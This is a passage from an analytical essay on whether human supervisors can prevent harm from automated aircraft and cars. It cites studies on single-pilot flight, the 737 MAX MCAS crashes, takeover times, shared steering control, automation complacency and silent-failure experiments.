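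These experiments revealed particular ways things can go wrong when nobody is there to check, but they can't show how much more dangerous flying with one pilot would be. The samples were tiny, the resting pilots in Munich waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping, and no crew there faced either emergency with both pilots on duty from the start. A second pilot also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Even with both pilots back in the cockpit, three Munich crews flew an extra hour to London with a double hydraulic failure because they left the engines' reverse thrust out of their landing calculations.

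### Collapse, sleep and checking

In their wider analysis, Zon and Roelen identify several jobs that a second pilot does without special equipment. The most important is noticing when the first pilot can no longer fly. In an older simulator study, crew members took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation as well as another person. Pilots are unlikely to accept wearing electrodes, and an eye tracker may not work well with sunglasses. A system that detects unusual control inputs is little use during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. Flight attendants could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would notice a problem much later than a second pilot would, and many cargo flights have no attendants.

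Zon and Roelen put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If this is the risk per flight hour, as is usual in aviation medicine, a lone pilot would collapse about 1,000 times more often than the certification rules allow a catastrophic failure to occur. If a second pilot were asleep on board during the cruise, the autopilot could keep the aircraft level until that pilot woke. With only one pilot on board, the aircraft would have to finish the flight by itself, so it would need most of the abilities of an airliner without pilots.

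A second difficulty is that pilots can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and people are poor judges of their own grogginess. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask before losing useful consciousness. The flying pilot may also need the toilet while the other pilot rests, but can't leave the cockpit empty. Healthy pilots go about every two hours on average, and some of the proposed rest periods are longer than that.

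The last difficulty is cross-checking, in which each pilot confirms what the other has decided and done. Computers can check predictable tasks, such as lowering the landing gear, but Zon and Roelen found no technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking other tasks. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) add that data from today's long flights can't be used to predict how alert a lone pilot would be, because three or four pilots take turns to rest and none of them spends hours alone.

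Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, which is weaker than proving it is less safe. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems being developed, so in several scenarios they could not estimate how well those systems would work. They judged single-pilot flight largely by current cockpits.

### EASA's next step and the replies

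EASA accepted the finding in June 2025 and changed the order of its work. It will first encourage more advanced equipment in two-pilot cockpits, including systems that monitor the crew's alertness and reduce their workload. The agency will consider smaller crews only if this "smart cockpit" proves its benefit with two pilots. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported that January in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

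The approach partly solves the problem of testing. If a new system ran on a tenth of the world's airline flights while two pilots remained in charge, it would accumulate 17 million flights in a little over four years, and the pilots would be there if it made a mistake. When a pilot stepped in, engineers would still have to work out what would have happened otherwise. Accumulating 3 billion flight hours would still take nearly four centuries, so engineers would have to establish the rates of individual catastrophic failures by analysis.

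Airbus had argued that new technology would allow crews to "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase", as Travel Tomorrow reported, and that pilots would benefit from better rest. The researchers could not say whether pilots would be less tired, since one would get more sleep while the other worked alone. Manufacturers can fairly object that a study of existing cockpits doesn't settle what a new one could do, but they had not supplied the evidence that would, and they were asking to change an arrangement with an exceptionally good record. Airbus also has a research project, DragonFly, on automatic diversion and landing. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that such projects may remain at the research stage for some years.

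Pilots' unions welcomed the result. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations called it "not a final verdict" but a reminder not to compromise safety for commercial convenience. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association also considered the idea stalled for now. Unions also have jobs to protect, so their opposition is weak evidence by itself, but the dangers they name match those the researchers found.

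The possible savings are uncertain. Diario Libre's *El empuje por automatizar los aviones para eliminar las posiciones de pilotos* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests that an airline with many long flights might cut its total costs by 2 to 3 per cent. Zon and Roelen expect no such benefit unless regulators also extend the hours a two-pilot crew may work, and they found no sign of plans to do so. If they are right, airlines would pay for new equipment and training but gain little, and under premise 1 a regulator would have no reason to accept even a small increase in risk.

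Premise 2 currently holds for airliners, because nobody has built one that can fly without pilots and shown that it would match pilots' safety record.

### Emergency landings without a pilot

Some smaller aircraft can already land themselves when the pilot can't. Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, sells a system called Autoland for several types of light aircraft. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It chooses an airport by comparing runways, weather, terrain and fuel, and announces the emergency by radio. It then lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

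Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engined turboprop carrying two pilots and no passengers, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland switched on automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The pilots had put on oxygen masks, were conscious throughout and could have taken control. The operator said the pilots chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed.

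One successful landing proves very little about reliability, but an emergency system doesn't have to be nearly as reliable as an airline crew. If the only pilot had collapsed and nobody else on board could fly, a system that worked only nine times in ten would still save nine out of ten aircraft that would probably have crashed. The same system would be intolerable for routine landings because it would crash one flight in ten. Certifying Autoland for emergencies is therefore no evidence that passengers could do without a pilot on an ordinary flight.

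### Air taxis and cargo aircraft

China went further in October 2023, when its aviation regulator certified the EH216-S, an electric aircraft with 16 rotors, two passenger seats and no pilot's controls, made by the Guangzhou company EHang. It follows pre-set routes while staff monitor it from a control centre. In March 2025 the regulator issued the first operating certificates, to companies in Guangzhou and Hefei, which opened the way to paid flights. The certificates cover short, low trips such as sightseeing, a far narrower operational design domain than an airline's.

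EHang reported about 40,000 trial flights by the time of certification. If none of them crashed, this would show with 95 per cent confidence that the aircraft crashes no more than once in about 13,000 flights. The true crash rate may be far lower, but the flights alone can't show that. Certification also relied on analysis and ground tests, and the aircraft follows stored routes that keep it away from many of the situations an airline crew has to handle.

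An airliner may also be the wrong comparison for a two-seat sightseeing aircraft. General aviation in the United States, which includes private flying, has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. A pilotless aircraft could be shown to be no worse after about 300,000 hours without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying eight hours a day would complete those hours in roughly a year, so premise 2 can be tested for small aircraft in much the same way as for cars. However, passengers might reasonably expect a taxi service to be safer than private pilots, and demonstrating a fatal accident rate ten times lower would require ten times as many hours.

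American companies began 2026 further from service. Wisk, which Boeing owns, had first flown its sixth-generation air taxi in December 2025 and did not yet have a certificate to carry passengers. The aircraft is designed to carry four passengers without a pilot, supervised by people on the ground. Wisk says its software should be easier to certify because it follows fixed procedures instead of making decisions it has learned. Joby and Archer, two better-known developers, have designed their first air taxis to carry a pilot.

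Pilotless freight flights could come sooner, because an aircraft with nobody on board can only hurt people on the ground or in other aircraft. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined cargo aircraft, with nobody on board in November 2023. It too had no certification for commercial use at the start of 2026. The company keeps a pilot on the ground, who can send the aircraft new instructions while its computers do the flying. If the radio link fails, the aircraft must fly without the pilot's help, so the remote pilot reduces the decisions left to the automation but can't be its only fallback.

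The harm from a crash depends heavily on the route. If an uncrewed Caravan has an engine failure over empty desert, the loss may be limited to the aircraft and its parcels. Over a suburb, the same failure could kill people in their homes, and near a busy airport a navigation error could put the Caravan in the path of an airliner. A regulator could therefore allow the desert route years before the suburban one, even though the aircraft and its estimated failure rate are the same.

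## What gives a human the ability to direct a system

Premise 3 in the argument from expected harm is that a human with the ability to direct a vehicle could prevent some of the harm. To have that ability, a person at the controls also needs authority, information, time and skill.

A person's ability to direct a system depends on authority, information, time and skill. Authority means that the system yields to the person's commands and that those commands can change what the vehicle does. On Qantas flight 72, the captain briefly had no authority over the aircraft, which did not respond at first when he pulled back on his sidestick. Information means that the person can tell what the system is doing and is about to do. Time means having long enough to notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out before a crash becomes unavoidable. Skill means knowing what to do and being able to do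 it. A passenger in a light aircraft whose pilot has collapsed may have working controls and an hour's fuel, but not the skill to land.

All four conditions have to hold for the same failure. In an invented example, a driver can override the steering in all of 100 harmful failures. The driver could recognise 90 of them, would have enough time to deal with 60 of those 90, and has the skill to handle 50 of those 60. The driver could therefore stop half of the failures. Making the steering easier to override would not raise that figure, but an earlier warning might.

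These conditions determine only whether the driver could stop a failure. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so the time available has to include the seconds she needs to look back at the road and understand the scene.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why being "in the loop" is not enough to give a person control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on affects what happens, but has too little information and too few options to control it. A person with real influence may still be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

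### Observability, predictability and directability

Engineers describe some of the same requirements as properties of the machine. A machine is observable if people can see what it is doing, predictable if they can tell what it will do next, and directable if they can change what it does. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) regard all three as steps towards meaningful oversight. They reviewed twelve articles on the subject and concluded that oversight requires more than transparency, because the operator must also be able to reverse a faulty decision.

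Observability and predictability give a human information about the system, and directability gives them authority over it. None of the three guarantees the time or skill to use that authority, because those also depend on the person and the situation. A driver whose car has an excellent display may still have too little time to react to a lorry blocking the road just past a blind bend.

Predictability can give the driver more time to intervene. A dashboard may correctly show that a car is in the middle of its lane, but not that it is about to follow old road markings into a row of cones. A driver who knows that the system confuses old markings with new ones can take the wheel before the roadworks, instead of having to wait for the mistake to begin. Drivers mostly have to learn about such weaknesses beforehand, because an explanation that takes ten seconds to read is useless in an emergency.

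Designers can give people more ability to direct a machine without automating it less. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the SAE driving levels for treating automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale. He argues that designers should usually aim for a high degree of both, as in surgical robots that let a surgeon make more precise incisions. But he makes an exception for devices such as airbags and anti-lock brakes, which have to act too fast for anyone to intervene. Their designers can't rely on a supervisor, so they have to reduce harm through careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. In the model of supervision, they have to lower f because p is zero.

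### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. One of these, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to vary with the moral reasons of the relevant people and with the facts that bear on those reasons. They take part of this from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Likewise, a car tracks the presence of pedestrians only if it would stop when someone is in its path and drive on when nobody is.

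A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It labelled new pictures correctly as long as only the wolves stood in snow, but would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that had learned to expect pedestrians only at crossings could drive safely for months and then fail to detect someone stepping out between parked vans.

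Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, explain how a partly automated car can fail this condition when understanding and responsibility fall to different parties. The manufacturer knows the limits of the car and of its drivers, but uses the terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver. The driver accepts it while overestimating the car or her own ability to take over.

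Neither condition requires anyone to intervene during a trip. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an outcome in the morally relevant sense from a distance and in advance. They therefore reject the view, held by some writers on autonomous weapons, that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, also applies the concept to people who are not in operational control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that human control can increase even as humans drive less, if the car responds to the intentions of designers, policy-makers and society as a whole.

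For example, a city might lower the speed limit outside a hospital because patients cross the road slowly. If every driverless car then slows down there, the cars are tracking the city's reason, and fewer patients are likely to be hurt, even though no human has braked. Changing the environment can help too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane. Both measures lower f without changing p.

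Tracking human reasons reduces harm only if those reasons are good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. A car that overtook with inches to spare because its owner liked to would track the owner's reasons and endanger other road users. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that a system under meaningful human control is less likely to cause accidents, but their argument is philosophical and would need confirmation from crash records.

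The ability to direct a vehicle is narrower than meaningful human control. It can help where tracking has failed, for instance if a car has not detected a patient but someone on board can see him and brake.

### The 737 MAX crews

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were trained, awake and at the controls, but they lacked information about the software that was counteracting their inputs. This software, MCAS, moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. According to Shneiderman, MCAS depended on a single sensor, and its designers believed that the software could not fail. The manual did not mention MCAS, and pilots had no training in overriding it.

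On 29 October 2018, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it took off from Jakarta. The captain used the switches on his control wheel to raise the nose more than twenty times, and each time MCAS pushed it back down. Another pair of switches would have cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but the crew did not use them. The aircraft crashed about eleven minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

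The crew therefore had authority and several minutes to use it, but no explanation for what the aircraft was doing. The night before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They knew no more about MCAS, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit, and they cut off the motor and landed safely. Missing information thus made the failure much harder to stop, though not impossible.

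Boeing and the American regulator then told airlines how to recognise the fault and switch off the motor. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched it off. They then had to move the tail by turning a cockpit wheel by hand, but at their speed the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too stiff to turn. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died. This crew had some of the information that the Lion Air pilots lacked, but not enough authority, because they could not turn the wheel and MCAS could counteract their other controls.

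The tracing condition was not met either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should not make this check impossible. Pilots could not check MCAS because the manual left it out. If responsibility depends on having had a real chance to understand the system, much of it shifts from the pilots to the people who designed and documented MCAS.

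### A stop button and a distant assistant

A robotaxi passenger whose only control is a stop button lacks authority, because the passenger can't steer and a Level 4 car may delay the stop. The button is useful when stopping is the right response and a few seconds make no difference, such as when a door isn't properly closed. Feng (2026) observes in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that passengers of a driverless service can choose destinations and answer the car's questions without being available to take control. Choosing a destination is a form of control, but it doesn't enable the passenger to prevent a collision.

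Of the conditions for directing a system, enough time is the one a remote assistant is most likely to lack. Suppose the pictures from a car take half a second to arrive, the assistant reacts in one second, and the command takes another half-second to reach the car. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres before it begins to respond. The same delay does no harm if the car has already stopped and needs the assistant to judge whether a bag is safe to drive over. It would also matter little to a ground pilot changing the route of a cargo aircraft in cruise.

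Distance can also leave an operator less informed. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on ships in which people who moved from the vessel to a remote control room found it harder to understand the situation accurately, though experienced operators did better. Someone watching a car through cameras has similar difficulties, since the cameras may miss what a person there would hear or feel.

### A driver with two seconds

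Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second, is two seconds (56 metres) from a stationary lorry and has not begun to brake. On a dry road, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop it in 55 metres. The driver could avoid the lorry by braking only if he reacted instantly, which nobody can do. He has authority over the car, can see the lorry and knows how to brake, but he does not have enough time to stop.

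Two seconds may still be enough to reduce the harm. If the driver brakes after 0.87 seconds, the car hits the lorry at about 66 km/h instead of 100, with less than half the energy. That may save a life, a benefit that a count of crashes would not show.

Drivers usually take longer than that. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them done in driving simulators. The times were measured from an alert, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Their overall mean was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles. The distances below are each time multiplied by the speed.

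| | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest study average | 0.69 s | 19 m |
| Average in manufacturers' reports | 1.14 s | 32 m |
| Average across the studies | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| Warning time below which an earlier review thought a fully distracted driver could not cope | 7 s | 194 m |
| Warning time that another review judged adequate | 10 s | 278 m |
| Slowest study average | 19.79 s | 550 m |

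A driver who is two seconds from the lorry and takes the average time to take over hits it at full speed. To stop in time, he would have to start reacting 131 metres away, because the car travels 76 metres while he takes over and another 55 while it brakes.

Drivers tend to use the time they have, so the average does not show how fast they can act when they must. In the slowest study, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. An earlier review of 25 studies found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A driver with two seconds would therefore probably react in less than 2.72 seconds. But Liang and colleagues report that short time limits also lead to overreaction and poorer driving, so the quicker response may be a violent swerve.

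Liang and colleagues find that once drivers have enough time, a longer warning adds little safety, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The researchers propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. This would suit different drivers better than a warning of fixed length, but a wrong prediction could leave a slow driver with too little time.

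### Slow drivers and silent failures

Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could have been much longer than the study averages, and that collisions come from the outliers. Liang and colleagues add that takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, so a warning based on the average will be too short for many people.

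In one experiment they cite, young drivers in dense traffic took an average of 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail, about one driver in ten would need more than 5 seconds and one in a hundred more than 7. The car would travel 98 metres in the average time and nearly 200 in 7 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, and slower when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Sound or vibration brought quicker responses than a purely visual alert or no alert. A silent failure gives no warning, so drivers will probably take longer to respond than the times for audible alerts suggest. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were also faster. Most real drivers will not have practised a few minutes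 earlier, so laboratory averages may understate real takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

The average of 1.14 seconds in manufacturers' reports comes from 1,143 takeovers in real cars. Liang and colleagues see this as a warning that simulators and roads can give different results. But the people in those cars were probably test drivers watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

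### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can take hold of the wheel without knowing why the car has signalled for a takeover. Liang and colleagues note that researchers count different events as the start of manual driving. Some use the first sign of physical readiness, such as hands returning to the wheel. Others use a deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of its travel. The time to reach the wheel hardly changes between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex, so a study that measured only that time could make an easy takeover and a very difficult one look equally safe.

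Even a deliberate input does not show that the driver understands the situation. Feng distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding it, intending to intervene and being able to control the car, and says that these develop at different rates. A driver who brakes at the sound of an alarm may not yet have seen the motorcycle behind. For this reason, Feng calls the driver's first input an incomplete measure of readiness.

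Drivers can take much longer to regain full awareness than to make their first movement. Saghafian and colleagues cite a figure of about 27 seconds for drivers to recover from a secondary task before taking over. At 100 km/h, a car travels 750 metres in that time, ten times as far as in the average takeover. The figure is second-hand and should not serve as a universal threshold, because recovery must depend on the task and the road. It does suggest that a driver given ten seconds to take over may respond while still working out what is happening.

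How much awareness a driver needs depends on what they have to do. Braking behind a stopped queue may require only a glance ahead, while changing lanes requires knowing what is alongside. A car that slows down and stays in its lane after alerting the driver makes the task easier and leaves more time for it.

### Traded and shared steering

Designers also have to decide how the system yields to the driver. In traded control, either the driver or the system steers, and the driver takes over by turning the wheel with enough force. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so drivers can feel through the wheel which way the system is steering and correct it continuously. But if a driver steers left around an obstacle while the system steers right, the two forces could cancel out and send the car straight into the obstacle.

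*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in a simulator study of 24 drivers aged 23 to 36. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. On a rural road, they overtook slower vehicles and avoided oncoming ones. They could steer but not change the car's speed, which was fixed at 50 km/h.

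Each person drove once manually and then eight times with automation, four times with each method in random order. In every automated trial, the system failed without warning and steered the car towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the rider. The car would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had done nothing. In the traded mode, a small force on the wheel switched off the automatic steering, which returned gradually after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

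George and colleagues recorded how quickly drivers responded, how hard they turned the wheel, how often they intervened and how close the car came to the motorcyclist. They also measured how smoothly the car moved and how much the driver and the system worked against each other. After each trial, drivers rated their sense of control, understanding, cooperation, responsibility, safety and trust from 1 to 10.

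Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster with shared control. They also intervened more often and with less force. The shortest time to collision, which measures how narrowly the car missed the motorcyclist, was 0.35 standard deviations longer. There was no clear difference in the smoothness of the ride or in the conflict between the driver's and the system's steering.

The time to collision is better evidence than the larger difference in reaction time. George and colleagues measured reaction time from the start of the automatic steering manoeuvre for both methods, but they detected the driver's response differently. They recorded a response when the two forces began to conflict in shared control, and when the driver gained authority in traded control. This difference may explain part of the apparent gain in speed. They calculated the time to collision in the same way for both methods,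 and its smaller improvement suggests that shared control gave drivers a slightly wider margin.

Drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to that margin. People who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. One explanation they offer is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which makes the driver feel more in control. They acknowledge that people may feel in control when their ability to change the outcome is limited. A manufacturer could therefore increase drivers' confidence without improving safety.

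With both methods, some drivers complained of forces that opposed what they intended to do. Drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood them when they and the system worked against each other more, although the software followed a fixed path and could not adapt to any driver. One driver felt forced into certain moves under shared control and felt less responsible for them, but ratings of responsibility were fairly high for both methods.

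George and colleagues call their results preliminary. The sample was small and came mostly from a university, and people may take more risks in a simulator than on a road. The drivers could not control their speed, and the steering systems were simple versions without alerts. Most of the expected links between behaviour and ratings did not appear.

The drivers also knew that the system might fail, and it failed in every automated trial, so they had good reason to stay alert. The experiment gives evidence of how well different steering arrangements work for a driver who is ready to use them. It can't show what the same driver would do after months without a failure, when attention may have lapsed.

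In this simulator the human was always right about the motorcyclist. George and colleagues suggest testing cases where the automation does better than the human, such as emergency braking or detecting a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. A wheel that yields easily could raise both p and w, because it would let a driver steer away from a motorcyclist the system had missed, but also into one the driver had not seen.

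## Whether humans use the ability when it is needed

Premise 4 in the argument from expected harm is that people who can direct a vehicle will do so often and well enough to prevent more harm than they cause. This can fail even when a driver has working brakes, a clear view and several seconds to spare, because the driver may be looking at something else. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1940s, and many of their findings count against the premise.

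### Why people stop watching

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps. About 24 times an hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Their performance changed little over the remaining hour.

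In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) applied this research to people who supervise automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's figures don't fully support this, since his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps in the second hour. But those jumps came every two or three minutes, whereas the driver of a good Level 2 car may wait years for a failure that would cause a crash.

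Supervisors also come to trust the machine with experience. Bainbridge observes that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The trust is partly reasonable, since each uneventful trip is some evidence that the system works, but uneventful trips are weak evidence about rare failures. A car that fails dangerously on one trip in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of completing 500 trips, which may take a year or more, without such a failure.

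People who trust a machine turn their attention to other things. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between good and poor. The difference disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task, which suggests that the volunteers could spot the failures but had stopped checking for them.

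In 2013 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways but needed a driver to keep watch. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras had recorded people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. Google then gave up on a system that hands control back to a driver and turned to cars that don't need one.

Some drivers make good use of the attention that automation frees. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analyses interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. One said that he no longer had to watch the lane markings and could look for threats further down the road. Another felt safe because he kept his foot near the pedal, ready to override sudden braking. But a third user did not want to be bothered with changing lanes,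 because he knew the car would "do it properly". The interviewees were recruited through social media, so they are probably keener on the technology than most owners, and nobody checked what they did on the road.

Finally, skills fade without use, and Bainbridge points out that experienced operators may lose theirs after years of monitoring. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. They may also know little about the plant's current state. Operators who ran a process by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

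In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, working out the next step on the route and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks. The sample was small, but the results suggest that extra practice at landing by hand would only partly prepare a crew for an emergency like Air France 447, where the pilots never recognised the stall.

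Most drivers of Level 2 cars still do plenty of ordinary driving, so skill loss is probably a smaller problem for them than inattention. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Drivers who learn in cars that do most of the steering could similarly lack manual driving skills.

### The effect on the prevention probability

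As a system improves, harmful failures become rarer, and people become less likely to catch the ones that remain. The supervised car gets safer only if the first effect is larger. The figures below are again invented and keep the earlier example's assumptions of 2 crashes per million miles in manual driving and 0.1 caused by harmful interventions. The driver covers 12,000 miles a year.

| Harmful failures per million miles | Time between failures for one driver | Share the driver can miss and still match manual driving |
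|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 0.19% |
| 100 | 10 months | 1.9% |
| 10 | 8 years | 19% |
| 2.5 | 33 years | 76% |

A driver who has to intervene every month can miss almost no failures but gets regular reminders to watch. If the car fails only ten times per million miles, the driver can miss nearly one failure in five, but may own the car for eight years before the first one and may have stopped watching by then.

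A more reliable machine can still reduce crashes even if it makes drivers complacent. If failures become ten times rarer and drivers miss twice as large a share of them, crashes from missed failures fall by 80 per cent. Supervised driving becomes more dangerous only if the share that drivers miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Laboratory studies show that the share grows, but they can't establish how quickly it would grow over years of driving.

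Supervision is most likely to break down when a system is reliable enough for people to trust it but still fails too often to run alone. People watch an obviously poor system because they expect it to go wrong, and a nearly perfect one hardly needs them. Designers can therefore sell a system so limited that nobody is tempted to leave it unsupervised, or wait until the machine is clearly better than a skilled human. They can also divide the task, automating only the parts that a machine does almost perfectly, as an automatic gearbox does, and leaving the person with continuous work.

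People can also struggle to judge the decisions of a very capable machine. Bainbridge notes that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. A driver can see that a car is heading for a lorry, but will find it much harder to judge whether a car that has slowed down for no visible reason has made an error or detected something the driver missed.

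### Experiments with silent failures

In three test-track experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues, working with Volvo Cars, had 76 participants supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. It gave no alert, so the experiments could test whether participants were watching without being prompted. Twenty-one participants, or 28 per cent, crashed.

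All 21 drivers who hit the object were looking at it at the time. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with it. The prevention probability for this failure was about 0.72, even though the drivers could see the danger and had only half an hour to become complacent.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether better displays could help. They put 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a moving simulator that played recorded city drives. One group saw an ordinary view of the road. A second saw boxes on the windscreen display around everything the car had detected, a third saw a green line showing the car's planned path, and a fourth saw both the boxes and the line. Half the drivers in each group drove by day and half at night.

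Each driver faced six silent failures. In three of them the hazard, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light, was in plain view. In the other three it was hidden at first, for instance behind a parked vehicle. The only clue to the car's mistake was on the display, where the box around the pedestrian was missing or the green line ran straight through the hazard.

Drivers took over in 186 events and did nothing in 32, an intervention rate of about 85 per cent. Six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 events, so these counts leave out about a quarter. The rate overstates how many crashes the drivers would have prevented. Wang and colleagues counted a response as a success if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10 per cent of its travel, and then paused the simulator. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision.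 A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so many of the later responses would have come too late.

Darkness and hidden hazards affected whether drivers took over much more clearly than the displays did. The odds of a takeover at night were about one-fifteenth of the odds by day, and they were about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden. The displays had no statistically significant direct effect on takeovers. Wang and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which the displays improved drivers' awareness of the situation and more aware drivers intervened more often. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, knowing how it had turned out, so a successful takeover may have raised the rating.

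Showing the car's intended path could be harmful. On a trust scale where the average score was 46, drivers who saw only the path scored 16 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes scored 21 points higher. The boxes alone gave the clearest improvement in awareness. A manufacturer that tested only whether customers trusted its display might therefore choose one that does little to help them notice a mistake.

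The study is also inconsistent about driving at night. Wang and colleagues describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers became more aware, but their results, which are a better guide than that description, show lower awareness and fewer takeovers at night.

Every driver in this experiment had practised on one silent failure and then met another about every five minutes. Participants in Victor's experiments drove for half an hour before their first failure, which is closer to an owner's experience, though a real driver would expect failures far less often. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly when automatic lane-keeping failed silently, and strayed out of their lane more often. In the other, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

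### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a trained operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs second by second what the system and the operator did.

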